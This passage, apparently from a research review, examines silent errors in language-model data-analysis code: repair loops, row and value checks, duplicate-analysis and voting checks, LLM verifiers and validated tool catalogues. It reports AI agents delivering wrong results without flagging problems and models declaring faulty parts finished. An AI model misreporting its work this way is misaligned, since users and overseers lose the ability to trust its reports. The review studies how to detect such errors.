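| Beskorovainyi, Llama-3.3-70B | about 619 of 1,452 (43%) | about 39 of 60 (65%) |
| Ni and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini with Plotly | about 32 of 121 (26%) | about 22 of 50 (44%) |

In every row, programs that needed a retry were wrong more often. This doesn't prove that the repairs caused the errors, because a model is more likely to fail at first on hard questions, and it would probably have gotten more of those wrong anyway. In Beskorovainyi's experiment, the repair prompt also left out the hints that BIRD supplies with its questions, such as what a term means, so the model had less information for the repair than for the first draft. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong, which affects both columns.

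Comparing repair with resampling would separate the effect of the edit from the difficulty of the question. Necula's two retry conditions come closest to this comparison, but they include only 20 repaired programs and 13 fresh ones, so the difference between them is weak evidence.

Other studies count wrong repairs without comparing them to first-time programs. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that had stopped working properly after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Some upgrades change a result without raising an error. Python's `sum()`, for instance, became more accurate for decimal numbers, so its totals may no longer match those in an old ledger.

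Three models each wrote four new versions of 52 such programs. The table shows how many versions ran cleanly on a typical input but failed hidden checks.

| Model | Ran cleanly | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 137 | 43 (31%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 174 | 65 (37%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 199 | 23 (12%) |

These figures show that repaired programs can run and still be wrong fairly often, even with a commercial model from 2026. But in some cases the model may have missed a change in the upgrade rather than introduced a new fault. The old programs no longer worked either, so most of the repairs that ran were an improvement.

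In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) counted a repair to statistical analysis code as successful only if the output matched the original, which is a suitably strict standard. They took five published studies whose R code reproduced the original results, and made 130 broken versions by inserting errors that ranged from wrong file paths to missing parts of the analysis.

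Models that received the script and the error log, and had up to five attempts, succeeded in 31% to 79% of cases, depending on the difficulty and how much background the prompt contained. Coding agents that could inspect the files and rerun the analysis succeeded in 69% to 96%.

This kind of success rate doesn't distinguish a script that still crashes from one that runs but gives the wrong result. The same design could measure silent errors if researchers counted the two separately and also gave the models intact tasks of similar difficulty, to see how often a program is wrong when it needs no repair.

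## Which checks catch silent errors?

A repair loop can respond to a silent error only if a check detects it. This requires semantic validation, which checks whether the code computed what was asked rather than just whether it ran. Every such check compares the analysis with something else, and what it uses for comparison determines which errors it can catch.

| Compared with | Can catch | Can still miss |
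|---|---|---|
| the shape of the input tables | lost or repeated rows, missing columns | wrong values in the right rows |
| the values in the data | a filter for a value that never occurs | a filter for the wrong value that does occur |
| a second analysis | slips that only one of the two contains | mistakes common to both |
| the question, as a language model reads it | missing or unsuitable steps | a misreading that the checking model repeats |
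| an expert's knowledge | implausible results | plausible wrong results |

### Rules about rows and columns

The easiest checks to run use invariants, which are properties that a step should leave unchanged. Ovcharenko and colleagues use two invariants in SemPipes, a Python library in which a language model writes individual steps of a machine-learning pipeline. One kind of step summarises a second table and joins the summaries to the main table, for example to record how many different products each shopping basket contains.

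SemPipes tests the generated code before using it. It draws 100 rows from the main table and cuts the second table down so that only 90% of the sampled keys have a match. It then runs the code and checks that the result has the original number of rows and still contains the original columns. Because some keys have no match, a join that drops unmatched rows fails the row check. If the code crashes or fails a check, the model receives the error message and writes a new version.

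A join with duplicate keys shows what the row rule catches. Here customer 2 appears twice in the second table and customer 3 is missing from it:

```
orders    = pd.DataFrame({"customer": [1, 2, 3], "amount": [50, 30, 20]})
customers = pd.DataFrame({"customer": [1, 2, 2], "city": ["Bonn", "Kiel", "Kiel"]})

orders.merge(customers, on="customer", how="left")    # 4 rows, total 130
orders.merge(customers, on="customer", how="inner")   # 3 rows, total 110
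```

The three orders add up to 100. The left join repeats the order from customer 2, so the result has four rows and the rule catches the error. The inner join, which keeps only rows with a match, also repeats that order but drops the one from customer 3. Its result has three rows, so it passes with a wrong total. A repair that only restored the row count could produce this version. Comparing the total before and after the join would catch both errors. The pandas setting `validate="many_to_one"` would also catch them, because it raises an exception if a key occurs twice in the second table.

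Two faults rarely cancel out exactly in a sample of 100 rows, but the sample can miss a rare fault. If 1% of orders belong to duplicated customers, a random sample of 100 orders includes at least one of them about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the share is 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. Repeating the check on the full table would cover every affected order.

Row and column rules also can't show whether the new values are right. Ovcharenko and colleagues print an example program that seems to compute a wrong value. To find the average value per unit in a basket, it adds up the price column and divides by the number of units. But according to the program's comments, that column holds the price of a single unit. For a basket with five units of one product at €10 each, the result would be €2 instead of €10, even though every row and column would be in place.

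### Checking operations against the data

Checks can catch more errors if they use the values in the data. Yan and colleagues ran the DS-STAR agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks to find out which errors such checks need to catch. DS-STAR has a language model verify its work, but 580 runs scored zero. In 405 of these (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. The most common fault was choosing the wrong data, for example by using the wrong file or filter. The audit left out runs with partial credit, so it probably undercounts results that were partly wrong.

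Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations while the agent works. RADAR first records what each file contains and whether it read all or only part of the file. A language model lists the information the question requires, and RADAR searches its records for each item. The agent receives the relevant rows and passages with their exact locations. Yan and colleagues call this evidence-preserving exploration.

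The agent then works through eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query in SQL, and has to declare the inputs of each query. Before a query runs, RADAR compares it with what earlier operations found. Suppose a query keeps only rows where the country is "United States". RADAR rejects it if that value is missing from a complete list of the column's values. The list counts as complete if:

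```
0 < d ≤ τ   and   entries in the list = distinct entries in the list = d
```

Here d is the number of distinct non-missing values in the column, and τ is the length of the longest list RADAR accepts. If the complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR returns those two values and the agent can correct the filter. If the agent has seen only the first few rows, the query runs, because "United States" might occur further down.

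Other rules reject column names that don't exist, or prompt the agent to specify how the rows of two tables match. The second rule prevents the faulty merge described earlier, which turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows. When a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR shows the agent the values involved and lets it decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct. RADAR can also have a model repair a failed query, but it discards the repair if the new query uses different data sources from the original.

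RADAR skips a rule when it lacks the evidence to apply it. This should keep false alarms low, but it also lets errors through. For example, a query that selects "USA" when the user asked about Canada can get through, because the value exists and the query runs.

### What RADAR achieved

The table gives scores out of 100 on the three benchmarks, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second-to-last column shows RADAR without its initial evidence from the files, and the last column shows it without its checks, feedback and internal repairs. DA-Code covers data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis.

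| Benchmark | Best other system | RADAR | No initial evidence | No runtime checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench (104 tasks) | 53.2 | 72.3 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| DA-Code (500 tasks) | 46.4 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| DABStep (450 tasks) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 44.2 | 42.2 |

Silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR. The number of tasks without a result also fell, from 84 to 24, so RADAR didn't reduce silent errors by leaving more tasks without a result. RADAR had 409 silent errors without the initial evidence and 377 without the runtime checks, so both parts were necessary for the full reduction.

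Even so, 28.1% of the results that RADAR delivered were silently wrong, compared with 41.8% for DS-STAR. Faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, but wrong choices of data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A check can detect a join with no pairing condition from the tables alone, but deciding which rows a question refers to requires interpreting the question.

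RADAR's lead over DS-STAR on DABStep came from the hard questions, where it scored 47.1% against 22.8%. On the 72 easy questions, it got four fewer right than DS-STAR. Scores also depend heavily on the model, as *DS-STAR* reports 45.2% on the hard questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about twice what the same agent scored with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But RADAR also led on KramaBench with two other models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 73.8 against 61.0 for the next best system.

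### Finding a hazard and handling it

A model may be able to handle a problem in the data but fail to check for it. Chen and Arifuzzaman (2026), in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, test the two abilities separately with DiscRun-Bench, a set of 33 data-preparation tasks based on ten groups of datasets. Some prompts describe only the task, while others also mention a hazard, such as unconverted units or a source that covers only part of the period.

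One dataset lists each day's members of the S&P 500 share index in a single comma-separated cell. A script that reads only the first company in each cell would produce a tidy table of monthly returns for one company instead of the whole index.

The benchmark scores the data for correctness and separately scores whether the accompanying explanation mentions the hazards, because a user who gets no warning has no reason to look further. It checks for these mentions with fixed keyword patterns, so the second score measures disclosure, not understanding.

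Chen and Arifuzzaman then put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a four-stage scaffold, a program that controls the order in which the model works:

1. **Plan:** the model reads the task and lists its goals, the likely input files and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the model does the work with this plan in its prompt.
3. **Verify:** a model reads the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
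4. **Resolve:** the system accepts the answer, retries with corrections or refers the case to a person.

With the scaffold, Haiku mentioned 90% of the relevant hazards, up from 74%. The share rose from 57% to 74% when the prompt gave no hint, and from 76% to 93% when the prompt pointed out the hazard. Haiku's average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90, higher than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.82 without the scaffold.

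Verification and retries added only 0.01 points to the task score. The verifying model read the answer but ran no new tests on the data, so it had little evidence of a mistake. Most of the gain came from better planning, which added about 0.10 points, and more tolerant reading of the submitted answers, which added 0.09 because Haiku had wrapped some acceptable answers in an extra layer of formatting. The more tolerant reading may also explain part of the rise in reported hazards, since Chen and Arifuzzaman could not measure its effect on that figure.

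Asking about hazards before the work starts therefore seems more effective than asking a model to review the answer, much as metadata in the first prompt prevented errors in Necula's Eurostat experiment. But asking beforehand helped only some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, both weaker than Haiku, did not improve. Even without the scaffold, Haiku and Sonnet nearly always reported unit conversions, but when the documentation didn't match the format of the files, they missed the problem in 36 of 37 cases.

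### Doing the analysis twice

When a question has no known answer to check against, a second, independent analysis can partly stand in for one. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, later named AIRepr, in which one model writes code and a step-by-step description of its analysis. A second model, the inspector, receives the description but not the code or the question, and writes its own program. If the two programs give the same result, the analysis counts as reproducible.

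Zeng and colleagues tested five models on 1,032 questions from three benchmarks and found that reproducible analyses were right more often than those that weren't reproducible. With GPT-4o on DiscoveryBench, whose questions come from real research, 39% of the reproducible answers were right, compared with 23% of the others.

The published percentages also show how well the method would detect silent errors. The next table counts analyses that ran. An analysis was "flagged" if the inspector, always GPT-4o, could not reproduce its result. The models used a standard prompt that asked them to think step by step.

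| Analyst and benchmark | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, DiscoveryBench | 75 of 137 (55%) | 22 of 62 (35%) |
| GPT-4o, QRData | 81 of 159 (51%) | 78 of 192 (41%) |
| GPT-4o, StatQA | 17 of 68 (25%) | 53 of 316 (17%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DiscoveryBench | 88 of 110 (80%) | 39 of 68 (57%) |
| o3-mini, DiscoveryBench | 47 of 130 (36%) | 27 of 76 (36%) |

The inspector missed between 20% and 75% of the wrong answers, and with o3-mini it flagged right and wrong answers equally often. This is partly because it tests whether the description is complete enough to rebuild the analysis, so a clear description of the wrong analysis passes. The models tested are also older, and current ones would probably write better descriptions.

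When an analysis failed the test, one version of the system had the first model redo it. Accuracy on the redone analyses rose by about four percentage points on average, though some of the gain may have come just from trying again.

### Choosing among several pipelines

Another check compares the results of several programs generated for the same question. The system described in *Data Agents* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) counts how many programs return each item. It then adds up the counts for all the items a program returns to get that program's "coverage score", and selects the program with the highest score.

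This rule can favour a program that returns too much. Suppose the question asks which customers spent more than €1,000 on food. Two programs correctly return Ana and Ben, while a third omits the food condition and returns Ana, Ben, Cem and Dua. Ana and Ben each have a count of three, and Cem and Dua each have a count of one. The correct programs each score 6 (3 + 3), and the faulty one scores 8 (3 + 3 + 1 + 1). Dividing each score by the number of items returned, or comparing complete answers, would avoid this.

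Li and colleagues also run each program on small invented datasets for which a model has worked out the expected answer. In another check, a model translates the program back into ordinary language so that it can be compared with the question. Removing all the feedback at once lowered accuracy, most noticeably on questions with many steps, but this doesn't show how much each check contributes.

### Mistakes that two analyses share

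Neither recomputation nor voting can detect a mistake that every version contains. As in the repeated bug fixes described earlier, models often make the same mistakes. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, found this with models from different companies. When asked for summary statistics of daily river flow, five of the six models averaged the flow by month before computing the extremes, which smooths out the highest and lowest days. In another task, several models converted the units of a climate simulation but not those of the observations they compared it with.

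Suppose 10% of questions lead every model to the same wrong answer. Each model has an overall error rate of 20%, and its mistakes on the remaining questions are independent and never match another model's. Two such models agree on about 81% of questions, and 12% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Five models all agree on only 60% of questions, and 17% of those answers are wrong. The share of wrong answers rises because requiring more models to agree removes correct answers but none of the shared mistakes.

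### Language models as verifiers

*DS-STAR* uses a language model to check, at each stage, whether the current plan and code are sufficient to answer the question. If they aren't, another model determines whether to change a step or add one, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

Replacing the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on DABStep only from 87.5% to 83.3% on easy questions and from 45.2% to 42.6% on hard ones, a difference of 13 questions out of 450. *DS-STAR* concludes that small models can verify plans effectively. But accuracy would also have changed little if the verifier's judgement had little effect, whichever model supplied it.

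The audit by Yan and colleagues gives a better idea of what the verifier misses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in every role, 405 of the 970 results that DS-STAR delivered were silently wrong. In each case, either the verifier had approved the work or the agent had run out of rounds. The audit doesn't give a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the verifier rejected a plan that was already right.

Research outside data analysis also suggests that language models are poor at judging finished work. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy, 2026) cites a study by Advani in which language models judged whether agents that reported success had actually succeeded. On one benchmark, no version of the judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

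Rodrigues and colleagues had four models write code for mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. When the models worked without any measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) produced a valid part with wrong dimensions that the model declared finished. This fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%) when the system measured each part and let a model declare it finished only after seeing the measurements of its final version. The measurements didn't include the target values or a verdict on whether the part was correct.

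Even with the same measurements as feedback, 14 of 156 attempts failed silently under the looser original rule for declaring a part finished. A data analysis system could adopt the stricter rule by requiring the model to look at row counts, units and totals from the final script before submitting an answer. The gain would probably be smaller, because a question about data rarely specifies what these should be.

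### Leakage checkers

Data leakage is easier to look for than most silent errors because it often has a recognisable form, such as fitting a scaler before splitting the table. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions with two language-model checkers. One checks the script for leakage, and if it finds any, the agent corrects the code. The other rereads the task description to see whether the script uses all the data provided.

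The published tests cover one competition for each checker. Without the leakage checker, the agent's refinements failed to improve its solution in a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship. In a competition about materials for electronics, the data-usage checker reduced the prediction error from 0.0591 to 0.0559. These examples show that the checkers can help, but one competition each is too little evidence to estimate how many leaks a checker misses or how often it flags sound code.

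A checker doesn't have to be a language model. *LeakageDetector* (2025) presents a plug-in for the PyCharm code editor that detects leakage and helps the user correct it. The plug-in detects only certain forms of leakage, so a script that passes can still contain others.

### Restricting the model to validated tools

A system can prevent the model from writing most of the analysis code, rather than check the code afterward. In ESFlow, built by Zhou and colleagues for climate research, the model chooses from 24 tools that experts have written and tested. It lists the tools to use, their order and their settings, and a separate program runs them. The tools contain the unit conversions and averaging formulas, so the model can't get them wrong.

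Six models attempted seven tasks four times each, both with the tools and by writing their own Python. After a crash, the model received the traceback and could attempt up to three repairs. The table gives the number of runs out of 168.

| Outcome | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after repairs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 137 | 143 | 9 | 15 |
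| Plausible but different numbers | 8 | 8 | 27 | 66 |
| Visibly wrong | 0 | 3 | 21 | 37 |
| Crashed or incomplete | 23 | 14 | 111 | 50 |

The last two columns show whether repairs add silent errors. Repairs got 61 of the models' own programs to finish, but only six of those matched the reference, while 39 gave plausible results with different numbers. The three models that did best with the tools, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, produced 26 of those 39. When the models used the tools, repairs added no silent errors.

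This comparison is stricter for free-form code than the figures suggest. A run succeeded only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit, and the reference was a hand-built workflow, presumably made with the same tools. A program that aligned two map grids in a different but defensible way would count as a failure. Still, many of the differences came from real mistakes, such as unconverted units.

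Validated tools don't prevent wrong settings. All eight silent errors made with the tools came from o4-mini. On one task, it repeatedly entered the period 1985–1989 as two separate years, so the tools correctly analysed the wrong data. During development, every model also chose the wrong variable for evaporation until Zhou and colleagues made the catalogue clearer.

This reliability comes with less flexibility. The 24 tools cover rivers and land surfaces but not the atmosphere or oceans, and a workflow can't contain conditions such as "if this test fails, use another method". Some language models build a workflow from unsuitable tools when the right one is missing. An expert can add a tool by writing a Python function and 10 to 15 lines of description, but somebody has to test and maintain it. If the climate model's output format changes, an outdated tool may produce silent errors.

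### What a human reviewer can find

An expert can check a result against knowledge that is in neither the data nor the prompt. One of the climate runs produced a chart showing identical rainfall in five of six river basins, including the Amazon and the much drier Orange in southern Africa. Zhou and colleagues expect any scientist in the field to reject such a chart.

GPT-5 made a less visible mistake in another run. Its program didn't allow for map cells that are partly ocean, so the basin averages were 1–2% off, but the chart looked right. Zhou and colleagues believe it "would pass visual review" if the reviewer had no reference, but they didn't test this on reviewers.

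In a small test of human review, an engineer judged 81 of the mechanical parts without knowing the grading program's results. The engineer had co-written the study but not the tasks or the grading program. The sample included 18 parts that had clear specifications and that the models had wrongly marked as finished. The engineer rejected 15 of them and accepted three. Another task's specification could be read two ways, and the engineer and the grading program used different readings. Everyday reviewers of data analysis would probably catch a smaller share of errors, because the engineer had exact dimensions to check and the sample contained many faulty parts.

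Having a person redo the analysis is slow and not completely reliable either. Zeng and colleagues had two experienced analysts each answer half of the 239 DiscoveryBench questions. They took about an hour per question, and 66.5% of their answers matched the benchmark's, compared with 35.6% for the best model result in the study.

Review takes less time if the system shows where an analysis could have gone wrong. Zeng and colleagues propose that a person read the description of the analysis instead of the code, once a second model has confirmed that the two match. An ESFlow workflow is typically about 15 lines, while an equivalent Python script is 100 to 300. The reviewer also needs the original question and a list of the choices it left open, such as which customers count as active.

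A description of the steps still doesn't show what happened to the data. For the join of orders and customers, a reviewer would need something like this:

```
Orders before the join:             3 rows, total 100
Orders after the join:              3 rows, total 110
Orders without a customer record:   1
Customers listed more than once:    1
```

The final total of 110 and the code both look plausible on their own. The first two lines show that the join changed the total, and the last two show why.
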